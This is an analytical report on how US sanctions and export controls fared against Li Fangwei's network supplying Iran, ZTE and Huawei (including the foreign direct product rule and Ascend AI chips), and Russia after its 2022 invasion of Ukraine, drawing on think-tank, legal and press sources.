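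The group then compared the names in American designations with Chinese company databases. King's College London's *Wanted* (2014) reported that the eight companies the Treasury had designated that April seemed to be only four. In The Diplomat's *Wanted*, two of the group's researchers did the same for the 26 company names in the federal indictment and found 12 documented companies. Each used at least one of the same two contact addresses, and they also shared telephone numbers and email addresses. Chinese companies do not have to register an English name, which made it hard to tell whether different English names belonged to the same company.

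Because of these mistakes, American officials several times asked China to act against companies that had closed or had never existed. Li often set up new companies soon after a designation, and more than once he let a designated company's business licence lapse. In 2008 the Chinese authorities apparently stopped him from registering companies in his own name, so he used the details of relatives and possibly associates.

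Liu (2018), in *Karl Lee, where is he now?*, added Chinese court records, online business advertisements and shipping data from a commercial trade database to the evidence on Li. Liu concluded that Li was almost certainly still active in Dalian, and that he, his family and associates were exporting dual-use goods to Iran and nearby countries. The companies' owners and officers kept changing, but the core people and physical assets stayed the same. Company registers can establish who owns a graphite factory, but not whether a particular shipment ended up in a missile.

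### Li's disappearance and the charges against Qiao

Li may have gone to prison in 2019. A German documentary released in 2023 presented circumstantial evidence, including a neighbour's account, that China had jailed him (Krzyzaniak 2023, *Karl Lee's Network Lives On*). Arnold and Salisbury (2023), in *Can the U.S. Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?*, think the arrest probably came from a secret deal between the Trump administration and Beijing. They judge that the American measures disrupted Li's business and made him substantially poorer, but did not put him in prison.

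His associates seem to have carried on. In May 2023 the Justice Department unsealed charges against Xiangjiang Qiao, an employee of Sinotech Dalian, a graphite manufacturer in Li's network. The Treasury had put Sinotech on the SDN List in 2014. Prosecutors accused Qiao of a scheme between March 2019 and September 2022 to supply Iran with isostatic graphite, a dense, fine-grained kind used in rocket nozzles and the nose tips of missiles. *Karl Lee Network Procures Controlled Materials for Iran's Ballistic Missile Program* (Cheng, 2024) describes two payments from a New York bank account to a front company in China, one of about $6,255 and the other of $8,840. No court has tested the charges, and Qiao was apparently still at large when Krzyzaniak wrote.

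It is less clear how busy the factory was. The film crew visited in August 2021 and found rusty machinery, weeds and nobody there. Krzyzaniak nevertheless thinks it was working, citing company records that showed at least eight employees, a satellite image of a truck beside the warehouse two months later, and the account of Li's brother, who ran the factory. This is weak evidence of large-scale production. But if the charges are right, people at Sinotech were still arranging graphite sales to Iran eight years after the Treasury designated the company.

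### Why naming his companies did not stop him

Li could replace a company much faster than officials could identify it. He also needed very little from the United States, so an Entity List entry would hardly have mattered to his sales of Chinese graphite to Iran. His goods were Chinese, some of them probably from his own factory, and his Iranian military customers paid mostly in euros.

The Chinese government could have stopped Li but for about fifteen years did not. Chinese officials said that several departments had investigated the case, but in 2014 The Diplomat could find little or no enforcement over the previous decade. It is hard to say how much of this inaction was protection and how much was indifference.

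Like Sandvine, LIMMT had a respectable business that it might have kept by giving up the customer Washington objected to. Sandvine left Egypt, but Li continued to serve both kinds of customer under new names, and it seems that he could do so for years without the consequences outweighing the profit.

Still, the designations made business harder for Li. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Designates Iranian Proliferation Network and Identifies New Aliases* quotes messages in which LIMMT begged a customer to pay a new company at a new account, because "otherwise, the money can be blocked as of last time". Banks had stopped several payments, and the name changes confused customers. The Treasury had an interest in showing that its sanctions worked, but Li's own messages are good evidence that they caused him trouble.

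The designations also made it possible to take Li's money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, his front companies made more than 165 transactions in U.S. dollars between 2006 and 2014, worth about $8.5 million. These payments broke American law because Li and LIMMT were on the SDN List. His companies' money was in Chinese banks, where American officials could not seize it, but those banks had accounts in the United States. The law allowed the government to seize an equivalent sum from these accounts, and it took about $6.9 million. For comparison, The Diplomat reports that the network was said to have earned $10 million from Iran between 2009 and 2013.

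All this probably made Li's goods more expensive for Iran, but the evidence is of blocked payments and lost money, and there is no series of prices to confirm it. The dollar ban must also have hurt his ordinary metals customers, who mostly paid in dollars, more than the missile trade it was meant to stop.

Others also used the American lists as a guide. Australia sanctioned LIMMT, and Japan put it on a list of companies of concern. King's College London's *The great takedown* (2014) reports that the online marketplace Alibaba kept advertising Sinotech for months after April 2014, then removed it when Project Alpha pointed out the designation. At least fifteen other Chinese trading sites still carried the company in November. Some Chinese companies also refused to complete sales to Li's network because the goods might end up in weapons, and in some cases local export-control officials intervened.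 Liu learned of these refusals because the network sued to force the sales through. The lawsuits suggest that Li had real difficulty buying in China, though the American designations may not have been the only reason.

The measures also had diplomatic drawbacks. Chinese officials warned in 2014 that the measures might harm cooperation against the spread of weapons. Arnold and Salisbury, in *Going it Alone*, argue that when the United States enforces its own rules abroad, other governments have less incentive to enforce theirs. This matters in Li's case because only the Chinese government could arrest him in China.

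### The embargo and UN sanctions on Iran

Since the 1990s the United States has also had an embargo on Iran, which covers goods, technology and services, whether they are sent directly or through an intermediary. Prosecutors charged Qiao with violating the embargo and with dealing on behalf of a designated company. The embargo applied whether or not officials had discovered his front company.

The embargo nonetheless could not reach Li's main business, because a Chinese company selling Chinese steel to Iran for euros needs no American exporter or bank. He became subject to American law mainly because he also wanted to use dollars.

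UN sanctions could in principle reach the rest. In December 2006 the Security Council required all states, including China, to prevent the supply of specified nuclear and missile goods to Iran. Western governments could then ask China to stop Li under its own obligations, whereas an American designation had no legal force in China. China's conduct in this case illustrates the point in the Belfer Center's *The Long Arm* that UN sanctions are legally binding but compliance varies a great deal.

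The Council loosened these rules after the 2015 nuclear agreement. States could then supply missile goods only with the Council's approval, and it called on Iran not to work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons. Those restrictions expired in October 2023, and for nearly two years the UN had no missile sanctions on Iran. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany brought back the older sanctions, using a procedure in the agreement that required no new vote in favour. China and Russia rejected the move as invalid.

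Chinese parts have continued to reach Iran. The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year* reports a Wall Street Journal analysis of Iranian customs data for the first half of 2026, when Iran was at war with the United States and Israel for much of the time. The analysis counted about 1,300 air shipments to the Iranian Defence Ministry containing dual-use components for drones and missiles. Some of these parts may be too ordinary for the UN's lists. The count shows that Iran is not close to being cut off from such parts, but without a figure for earlier years it cannot show whether the renewed sanctions reduced the trade.

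Iran developed its missiles throughout the embargo and the UN sanctions. The Belfer Center believes that supply restrictions are more likely to slow a weapons programme than to prevent it from succeeding. That may well be true of Iran, but nobody can tell from Li's shipments how long the delay was.

### Listing an address in Hong Kong

In 2024 BIS began listing addresses as well as companies, initially to hinder diversion to Russia through Hong Kong. This might also help against networks like Li's. His companies had many names but few addresses, so a bank or exporter that checked the address could have connected a new company with the old ones.

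Most of the addresses BIS chose belong to company secretaries, firms that register companies for clients and often lend them an office address. The Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole* counts 18 listed addresses in Hong Kong and one in Turkey. More than 1,400 companies and other bodies used the 16 addresses that BIS listed in 2024, according to Kharon, so each listing covered far more front companies than BIS could have named one by one. It also covered any legitimate companies that shared the address.

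BIS added the other three addresses in October 2025 because of their links to Emily Liu, a Chinese trader who had supplied Iran's military for nearly two decades. Two were adjoining rooms on the sixteenth floor of an office block, where a family of company secretaries had served the network since 2014. The secretarial firm then working for the network had left the rooms in January 2025, nine months before BIS listed them.

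Company secretaries can move, much as traders can change names. Another firm on the same floor moved to a different building about a month after BIS listed its office in June 2024. In a possible sign of caution, one secretary resigned from two clients about a month after the Treasury designated each of them. The Wisconsin Project suggests that BIS follow the secretaries to their new offices, which would be less work than following every client.

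Research on Iran's drone suppliers suggests how many clients there might be. FDD's *U.S. Sanctions China-Based Front Companies Procuring Drone Components for Iran* (2025) describes an Iranian buyer whose front companies the Treasury designated in February 2024. New companies in Hong Kong took over the purchasing, and the Treasury designated them a year later. Nye and Sun, in *PRC Supply Chain Ecosystem Behind Iran's Drone Campaign*, compared Treasury designations with Chinese company records as of March 2026. One supplier of aerospace parts had about $14,500 in registered capital and was officially registered to sell e-cigarettes and chewing gum. An engine maker had no employees left in the year the Treasury designated it, while a related company under the same chairman had 63 employees and was building a new plant.

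Nye and Sun conclude that lists of names cannot keep up with small suppliers, and they prefer controls on the manufacturing capacity behind those suppliers. Their company records support the first point well. They also cite the rapid growth of Russian drone production while the lists were getting longer, but this is weaker evidence because production might have grown even faster without the lists.

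Address listings are also limited because they restrict only goods subject to American rules. Drone makers are replacing American parts with Chinese ones, and small Chinese factories have little fear of Western sanctions, according to the Hindustan Times' *China is still supplying drone factories in Iran, Russia despite U.S. sanctions*. In March 2026 a company in Xiamen sent an email expressing sympathy for Iran and offering German-designed drone engines. Iran Watch received a copy, apparently by accident. The sender said the company had not exported any of the engines to Iran. If it did, it could ship them directly from China, with no American exporter to check the address.

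## ZTE and Huawei

Unlike Li Fangwei, China's two largest makers of telecom equipment needed American suppliers to run their businesses. ZTE and Huawei, both based in Shenzhen, built phones and mobile networks with American chips and software, and US officials accused both of supplying Iran in breach of the embargo. ZTE eventually paid nearly $2 billion, replaced its leadership and accepted ten years of probation. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019 and has become China's leading designer of AI chips.

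### ZTE's settlement and the ban that followed

BIS listed ZTE in March 2016, citing internal company documents about how to supply Iran with American equipment through intermediaries. The listing did little immediate damage because BIS issued a temporary licence for ZTE's suppliers within about two weeks and kept renewing it while the two sides negotiated. In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations of the EAR, and BIS took it off the list.

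The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018) describes a years-long conspiracy to build and run networks in Iran with American equipment, as well as illegal shipments to North Korea. ZTE had destroyed records to hide the trade. It agreed to a combined civil and criminal penalty of $1.19 billion, then a record. According to Orrick's *ZTE Trade Controls Denial Order* (2018), ZTE had to pay at least $892 million of this and accept an independent monitor. It also agreed to a seven-year denial of its export privileges, which the Bureau suspended but could activate if ZTE broke the agreement.

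ZTE broke its settlement with the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) by misreporting how it had disciplined staff. Akin Gump's *Denial of Export Privileges for ZTE* explains that the company had promised to dismiss four senior employees and discipline 35 others. ZTE sent BIS two letters about their punishment, then admitted in March 2018 that the letters contained false statements. On 15 April BIS activated a suspended order denying the company export privileges until March 2025.

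The order put ZTE on the Denied Persons List, and suppliers had no realistic prospect of a licence. They could not send ZTE even ordinary EAR99 parts or commercial software, according to *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE*, a note by the law firm Wiley. American companies supplied 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, including the Qualcomm chips in its phones, according to an estimate published on the legal website JD Supra. On 9 May, less than four weeks after the order, ZTE told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its main operations had ceased.

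ZTE signed a new settlement with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in June. It had to pay $1 billion within 60 days and put another $400 million in escrow at an American bank (*Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018*, 2018). It also agreed to replace its board and senior managers, and to pay for a team of compliance officers chosen by BIS. If ZTE breaks the terms during a ten-year probation, BIS can take the $400 million and impose a new ten-year denial order. BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, after 89 days, although members of both parties in Congress wanted to reinstate it (*Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE*, 2018).

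### Why ZTE gave way

ZTE could not make phones or base stations without American parts, and it would have run out of money before it could replace them. It could do what BIS asked, which was to pay a fine and dismiss managers, and still keep its business intact, and BIS had said what it would give in return. Sandvine was in much the same position in 2024.

Temporary licences had spared ZTE most of the effects of its 2016 listing, and after the first settlement the company lied to the officials supervising it. It made the larger concessions only after the denial order stopped its production. Politics also helped end the ban. On 13 May 2018, during trade talks with China, President Trump wrote that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business quickly. Without that intervention, ZTE might have waited longer for terms, or BIS might have refused to offer any.

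ZTE's surrender showed other Chinese companies what an American ban could do, and the ban also influenced policy in Beijing. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from autumn 2023, calls the measures against ZTE and Huawei a landmark for Chinese security officials. China had been subsidising its chip industry for years, but after 2018 its leaders treated self-sufficiency in chips as a matter of national security, and the government has put more than $100 billion into it.

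### Huawei's listing in May 2019

BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates in May 2019, and later added more than 80 others. The stated reasons were that Huawei had sold technology to Iran, lied to US officials about it and tried to obstruct the investigation. Officials also worried that China could spy through Huawei's 5G networks, and the United States was already excluding the company's equipment from US networks.

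More than seven years later, on 24 November 2026, a jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026). It acquitted the company of racketeering and of conspiring to obstruct justice. Business Standard's *Huawei convicted in US of aiding Iran* explains that prosecutors showed Huawei had run its Iranian business through Skycom, a subsidiary that it had described to banks as a partner. Huawei will appeal, and the court has set sentencing for September 2027. BIS could list Huawei without waiting for a verdict because a listing requires only reasonable cause.

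By some rough measures, Huawei depended on American suppliers as much as ZTE did. In *Backfire*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Balbontin (2025) found that American companies made up 33 of Huawei's 92 main suppliers and accounted for about a third of its expenses. But Huawei had more time to prepare, and had been doing so since a critical congressional committee report in 2012. In 2018 alone, it increased its stocks of raw materials, which include electronic components, by more than 86 percent. After the listing, BIS issued a series of 90-day licences that let Huawei keep receiving some American technology, such as software updates, until August 2020.

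Huawei also had HiSilicon, a subsidiary that designed its own phone and network chips. The day after the US government announced the controls, HiSilicon's head told staff that they had been preparing a "spare tire" for the company's survival.

It is also unclear what Huawei could have offered to get off the list. American officials began by punishing its conduct, but within a year they were trying to deprive it of advanced chips. Balbontin writes that they aimed to "kill" or "cripple" the company. If so, Huawei could not have satisfied them by changing its conduct.

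### One chip under the foreign direct product rule

The May 2019 listing covered only items subject to the EAR. Most chips made abroad were not subject to it, so American companies such as Intel and Qualcomm could keep selling Huawei many of the chips they produced outside the United States. Huawei was also replacing American chips with ones that HiSilicon designed and foreign factories made.

Suppose HiSilicon designs a phone processor in Shenzhen, using American design software. It sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's leading contract chipmaker. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, partly with American machines, and ships it to a phone factory in China. The chip never passes through the United States.

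Under the 2019 listing, TSMC needed no licence to ship the chip to Huawei. The EAR covered a foreign-made product going to China if more than a quarter of its value was controlled American content. TSMC had bought its machines legally, and they did not count as content because they stayed in the factory. The chip therefore fell far below the threshold.

In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to cover this chip. The rule now applied the EAR to a foreign-made chip if a listed Huawei company had designed it, the factory used certain American equipment, and the seller knew the chip was going to Huawei. TSMC therefore needed a licence. It had 120 days to ship chips already in production without one, and Huawei used that time to build up its stocks.

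The May rule still let Huawei buy processors designed by other companies, even if they were made on the same production line as its own designs. In August 2020 BIS removed the condition about who designed the chip. From then on, a supplier needed a licence for any chip made with the specified American technology if Huawei was a party to the sale or would put the chip in its products.

| Chip for Huawei | After May 2019 | After May 2020 | After August 2020 |
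|---|---|---|---|
| Made in the United States | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Designed by Huawei and made in Taiwan on American equipment | No licence | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Designed by another company and made in Taiwan on American equipment | No licence | No licence | Licence needed |

The rule lets the United States restrict sales between two foreign companies, and TSMC obeyed it. TSMC had much to lose, because it needs American machines, spare parts and software every day, and the ZTE case had shown what happens to a company that loses its American supplies. A chipmaker that is already under American restrictions, and whose government wants it to supply Huawei, has much less reason to comply. China's largest contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), was soon in that position.

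### Licences for the suppliers of Huawei and SMIC

While closing these gaps, the Commerce Department also approved sales. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it granted 113 licences worth $61 billion to Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion to SMIC's, according to government documents that Reuters analysed and CSIS cites.

These values are ceilings, and actual sales must have been much lower. By Balbontin's figures, American exports to Huawei were a little over $11 billion a year when BIS listed it, so $61 billion would have covered more than five years of purchases at that rate. SMIC's revenue in 2020 was only about $3.9 billion. Exporters can ask for more than they expect to sell, and a licence usually lasts several years.

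The licences approved for Huawei's suppliers show that a listing with a presumption of denial can leave a lot of trade in place. Officials seem to have tried to separate older technology from new. Qualcomm could sell Huawei chips for 4G phones, Intel could sell it laptop processors, and Microsoft could supply Windows. The Commerce Department could also end this trade at any time. It revoked the Intel and Qualcomm licences in May 2024, and Microsoft's expired in March 2025. Qualcomm had earned $560 million from Huawei between October 2023 and May 2024.

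SMIC's licences had more to do with how BIS wrote the company's entry. When BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, it set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, and promised to judge other applications case by case. (These figures name generations of chipmaking technology, and lower ones mean smaller and denser circuits.) Hardly any machine is uniquely required for advanced chips. Industry sources told CSIS that more than 90 percent of the equipment in a factory can sometimes be reused from one generation to the next. Exporters truthfully said so in their applications, and Commerce often approved them. American companies also made some machines in Singapore and Malaysia, and in some cases those needed no licence.

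CSIS concludes that the SMIC entry definitively blocked almost nothing except extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. The only supplier of complete EUV machines is ASML, a Dutch company, and the Dutch government refused to let them go to China. After August 2021 Commerce usually refused licences for SMIC's most advanced factories, but by then SMIC may already have been selling 7-nanometre chips. It was certainly selling them by July 2022, three months before the United States introduced country-wide controls on chipmaking equipment for China.

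### Phones and networks

The 2020 rules badly damaged Huawei's phone business. The company sold 240 million smartphones in 2019, but in early 2023 it hoped to sell only 30 million that year. Its total revenue fell 28.5 percent from 2020 to 2021. Expansión's *De los celulares a los chips de IA* (2026) puts the loss at about $30 billion a year at its worst.

Part of this fall came from Huawei's sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in late 2020. A group of buyers that included state-backed investors paid about $15 billion for it. Because Honor was no longer part of a listed company, it could buy foreign chips again. Huawei saved its own stock of chips for network equipment and its most expensive phones. Balbontin, who compiled the market shares below, points out that Huawei and Honor together still averaged 29 percent of the Chinese phone market from 2022 to 2024.

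| Huawei's market share | Before the 2020 rules | Low point | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones worldwide | 20% (2019) | almost zero | 4% (December 2024) |
| Smartphones in China | 38% (2020) | about 5% (2021) | about 18% (April 2025) |
| Smartphone processors worldwide | 16% (mid-2020) | zero (mid-2022) | 4% (early 2025) |
| Radio equipment for mobile networks worldwide | 30% (2016) | none reported | at least 31% |

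The controls did the least harm to Huawei's network business, the part that had originally worried American security officials. Balbontin puts Huawei's share of the world telecom equipment market in 2024 at 34 percent in one place and 31 percent in another, both times two points higher than in 2018. Base stations need far fewer advanced chips than phones do, so the stockpile lasted longer. Huawei also had loyal customers at home, such as the state-owned carrier China Mobile, which planned to give it 60 percent of its contracts for 5G base stations in 2021.

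On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a 7-nanometre processor that HiSilicon designed and SMIC made. SMIC had no EUV machines, but older equipment can make 7-nanometre chips, more slowly and at greater cost. CSIS thinks the designers probably used pirated American software. SMIC's factory certainly relied on American machines, since every 7-nanometre factory in the world uses them.

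The phone proved that the United States had failed in its explicit aim of keeping 7-nanometre technology from Huawei and SMIC. It also showed the length of the delay, since Huawei had sold phones with 7-nanometre chips from TSMC in 2018 and took five years to get back to the same generation. Apple launched a phone with a 3-nanometre TSMC chip a month after Huawei's.

### Ascend chips in 2026

Huawei expects its Ascend AI chips to bring in about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). It reportedly aims to make about 750,000 units of the 950PR, its main current Ascend model, though that would still not meet demand. SMIC makes the chip with a 7-nanometre-class process and gets far fewer usable chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does.

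AP's *Nvidia’s AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) cites analysts who consider the newest Ascend chips roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures. Nvidia has since sold much faster chips, and Huawei makes up for some of the difference by linking large numbers of chips into "super-nodes" that work as one computer. In September 2026 Huawei reported that customers had installed more than 1,000 super-nodes built with the older 910C chip, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* cites people familiar with the work who said the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Ascend chips. If DeepSeek succeeds, Huawei will have shown that its chips can both train and run a leading model.

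Estimates of Huawei's share of the Chinese market vary widely. The research firm Bernstein put it at about 40 percent in 2025 and expects about 50 percent in 2026. The broker Everbright Securities put it at a fifth in 2025, double the share of two years earlier, according to the Hindustan Times article *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

Huawei's output is small compared with the world market. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to supply less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia's in 2026, according to Znews' *Mỹ không hạ được Huawei*, a Vietnamese summary of a New York Times report. Huawei is unlikely to match even Nvidia's present scale before about 2030.

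The listing is an important cause of this shortage. TSMC cannot legally make Ascend chips for Huawei without a licence, although it produced some after Huawei ordered them through another company. Huawei therefore depends on SMIC, which has limited capacity and trouble obtaining advanced machines. Memory is also scarce. The Chinese company CXMT has begun producing a type that Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

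Huawei hopes to make up for its lack of EUV machines by stacking circuits in layers instead of shrinking them. It thinks the method is ready for phones, but the head of its chip business, He Tingbo, does not expect to use it in AI processors before 2030, according to Sky News Arabia's *عودة هواوي القوية تختبر حدود القيود الأميركية على الرقائق*.

### The warning to users of Ascend chips

In May 2025 BIS turned to the users of Huawei's chips. It published guidance on three models, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, which it presumed had been made in violation of American rules. Huawei had designed the chips and the factory had almost certainly used American equipment, so the manufacturer needed a licence to supply them under the foreign direct product rule. BIS believed the manufacturer had not obtained one.

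A separate part of the EAR, General Prohibition 10, forbids anyone to deal in an item that they know has been involved in a violation. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) explains that this covers buying, selling, financing, repairing or using the chips. The prohibition applies to people of any nationality in any country, so a data centre in Malaysia that ran its own software on an Ascend 910C could break American law without dealing with any Americans. The presumption also covers similar chips from other Chinese companies, though in principle a user can overcome it by showing that the maker had permission.

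AFP's *How the US-China chip conflict is evolving under Trump* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department first announced that using Ascend chips "violates US export controls". The department soon changed this to a warning about the risks.

Chinese customers including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have ordered Ascend chips for 2026 despite the guidance, and Beijing encourages them to buy Chinese chips. The guidance is more likely to deter a bank or cloud company outside China that also does business with Americans. Huawei currently has few chips to spare for export, so it is hard to tell how many foreign sales the guidance has prevented.

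### Whether the controls backfired

Balbontin argues that the controls made Huawei stronger and more innovative while hurting its American suppliers. Huawei kept its lead in telecom equipment, designed its own chips, and replaced Google's Android with HarmonyOS, an operating system that now runs on more than a billion devices. Balbontin estimates that American companies lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024.

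Balbontin modeled that estimate by assuming that American suppliers would have kept their third of Huawei's operating costs without the controls, and that they kept 15 percent with them. He chose 15 percent to be cautious, since anecdotal evidence suggested between 5 and 10 percent. He then varied how fast Huawei would have grown and whether it would have been dropping American suppliers anyway, which gave losses of between $33.9 billion and $46.9 billion. The losses were clearly large, but the exact figure depends on how many American parts Huawei would have replaced without the controls. Industry sources told CSIS that even before the 2020 rules, American companies were losing sales because Huawei was switching to chips it had designed itself.

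The claim about innovation is weaker, because much of the work Balbontin describes came before the listing. Huawei's research spending more than tripled in real terms between 2013 and 2020, then grew more slowly, although it set records in 2023 and 2024. The company was working on its own operating system by about 2014. American pressure may still have prompted the work, since Huawei's preparations followed the 2012 report from Congress. If so, the threat of controls did more to make Huawei self-reliant than the controls themselves. The Chinese government also paid for some of the recovery, including about $30 billion for chip factories.

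Analysts who think the controls worked point to Huawei's large setbacks. It took five years to return to 7-nanometre phone chips, its share of the world phone market is a fifth of what it was, and it still cannot make enough AI chips for China, let alone for export. The same Hindustan Times report on Nvidia's Chinese customers puts China at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips, but that gap is weaker evidence of the controls' effect, because SMIC was already years behind TSMC when BIS listed Huawei.

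CSIS distinguishes evidence that controls have not achieved everything from evidence that they are useless, and the figures here are the first kind. The controls delayed Huawei wherever it needed large numbers of advanced chips but barely affected the rest of its business. They neither destroyed the company nor changed its conduct, so they failed if officials wanted either result.

The Ascend business owes its growth partly to country-wide export controls, which are separate from Huawei's listing. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Expansión, argues that American restrictions on Nvidia gave Huawei a captive market. Beijing has added to their effect by discouraging companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington does allow. The listing, by contrast, limits how many chips Huawei can make. A simple comparison of Ascend sales before and after 2019 therefore mixes the two effects.

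Balbontin's most persuasive evidence of a backfire is Huawei's switch from Teradyne, an American maker of chip-testing machines, to its Japanese rival Advantest. Teradyne had to stop supplying Huawei, but Advantest did not. Between 2020 and 2024, Advantest's share of the world market rose from 43 to 58 percent, while Teradyne's fell by about as much. Advantest also gained from the boom in AI chips, so Huawei's orders cannot explain the whole shift. But Huawei still got its testing machines, and the United States had no agreement with Japan, its ally, to block such sales.

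## Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies, including Japan, jointly restricted exports to Russia as a whole.

### Licences for a whole country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) took effect on 24 February, the day of the invasion. It required a licence to send any recipient in Russia goods from seven of the ten categories on the Commerce Control List, according to National Law Review (2022). These seven cover electronics, computers, telecommunications, sensors, navigation, ships and aircraft. BIS applied the same controls to Belarus, Russia's ally, on 2 March. In April, its *Expansion of Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus Under the Export Administration Regulations* added the other three categories,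 which include machine tools, so that every item on the list needed a licence for either country.

The February rule also extended the foreign direct product rule, which BIS had used against Huawei, to goods bound for anyone in Russia. It set a general policy of denying licences, with case-by-case review in certain circumstances (Federal Register, 2022). The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that exporters in countries with substantially similar controls did not need an American licence for these foreign-made goods. This exemption gave allied governments a practical reason to pass matching rules, since their companies could then deal with licensing officials at home.

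The European Union adopted its controls on 25 February, and Britain acted the same month, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2024). *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) compiles the bans of 35 countries by product. By July 2024 these bans covered 36 percent of Russia's pre-war imports by value, a very large share for export controls but well short of an embargo.

The allies' lists of banned products differed. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, Egorov and colleagues scored the similarity of the EU's list to Britain's at 0.89, to the American list at 0.50, and to Taiwan's at 0.16. Russia could in theory have bought a product banned in Germany from another ally that still allowed it, but customs records show little sign that it did so on a large scale.

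### The parts found in Russian weapons

The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan agreed on a Common High Priority List to focus enforcement on the goods that mattered most to the war. The list contains 50 types of goods that Russia needs for its weapons, including many that investigators had found in wreckage. Each has a six-digit customs code, so a customs officer or bank can check a shipment without knowing the American control list.

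The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks Russia's imports of these goods. The table draws on its two 2026 reports, both titled *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, by Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (April 2026) and Risinger and Hilgenstock (July 2026).

| Tier | Goods | What happened to Russia's supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Dutch shipments stopped. Hong Kong became the largest source but sent much less |
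| 2 | Wireless, satellite-navigation and passive electronic parts | China's share grew. Suppliers outside China charged less than the world price |
| 3.A | Other electronic components, navigation equipment, digital cameras | China's share grew. Imports from India surged and collapsed in 2024 |
| 3.B | Bearings, optical parts | Probably little decline, because Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand replaced Western suppliers |
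| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing circuit boards | China's share grew, and Russia paid well above the world price |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Imports rose above the pre-war level, mostly from China |

### How far imports fell

Direct sales to Russia from the allies almost disappeared. China's share of Russia's priority imports rose from 25–30 percent before the war to 75–85 percent. Even so, Risinger and Hilgenstock found that total priority imports stayed below half their pre-war value for an extended period, while Russia's arms factories were expanding.

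Earlier estimates suggested that the controls were far less effective. The KSE Institute (2024) counted $8.77 billion of priority imports in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 percent below the pre-sanctions level. FREE Policy Briefs cites a Bruegel figure of $12.5 billion for the whole of 2023, 2 percent below the pre-sanctions level.

The gap comes largely from differences in the data. Researchers had Russian customs records for 2023, but the records available for later periods were incomplete. The 2026 trackers instead rely on what other countries report selling to Russia. Those countries have a motive to hide such sales, and the United Arab Emirates reports none. Risinger and colleagues compared the two kinds of data and concluded that their method undercounts the trade, probably most for goods from China and Hong Kong. The reported fall of more than half is therefore probably too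 large. The Russian records suggest that imports of these goods had nearly recovered by 2023, at least in dollar value.

Egorov and colleagues used Russian customs records up to December 2023 to try to estimate what Russia would have imported without the controls, which a raw total cannot show. They compared imports that a country had banned with imports that nobody had banned, before and after the invasion. Their method accounted for anything that affected all trade in one product, such as wartime demand for engines, or all trade with one country, such as a general boycott by its companies.

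Russia's imports of banned products from the countries that had banned them fell by 55 percent on average, relative to unbanned trade. Imports of the same products from countries friendlier to Russia, such as China and Turkey, rose by about 140 percent, but from a lower base. Across all sources, imports of banned products were 27 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Diverted goods and substitutes made up for about half of the loss.

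However, Egorov and colleagues found no significant fall in imports of parts that Ukrainian military intelligence had identified as important for Russian weapons, and the value of chip imports rose to about twice its 2021 level. That seems to contradict the KSE finding that Russia struggled to replace its integrated circuits. But Egorov and colleagues included simpler parts such as diodes, and the Russian records contain shipments that exporters' statistics miss. Also, if prices rose, the number of chips imported would have less than doubled.

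### Western brands from new sellers

Goods reached Russia through mainland China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, according to Bruegel's *Using the financial system to enforce export controls*. Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan also bought far more from the EU and other allies than before, and much of what they bought probably went on to Russia. Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025), in *Dodging Trade Sanctions*, found that Russia-friendly countries became 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to export military goods to Russia.

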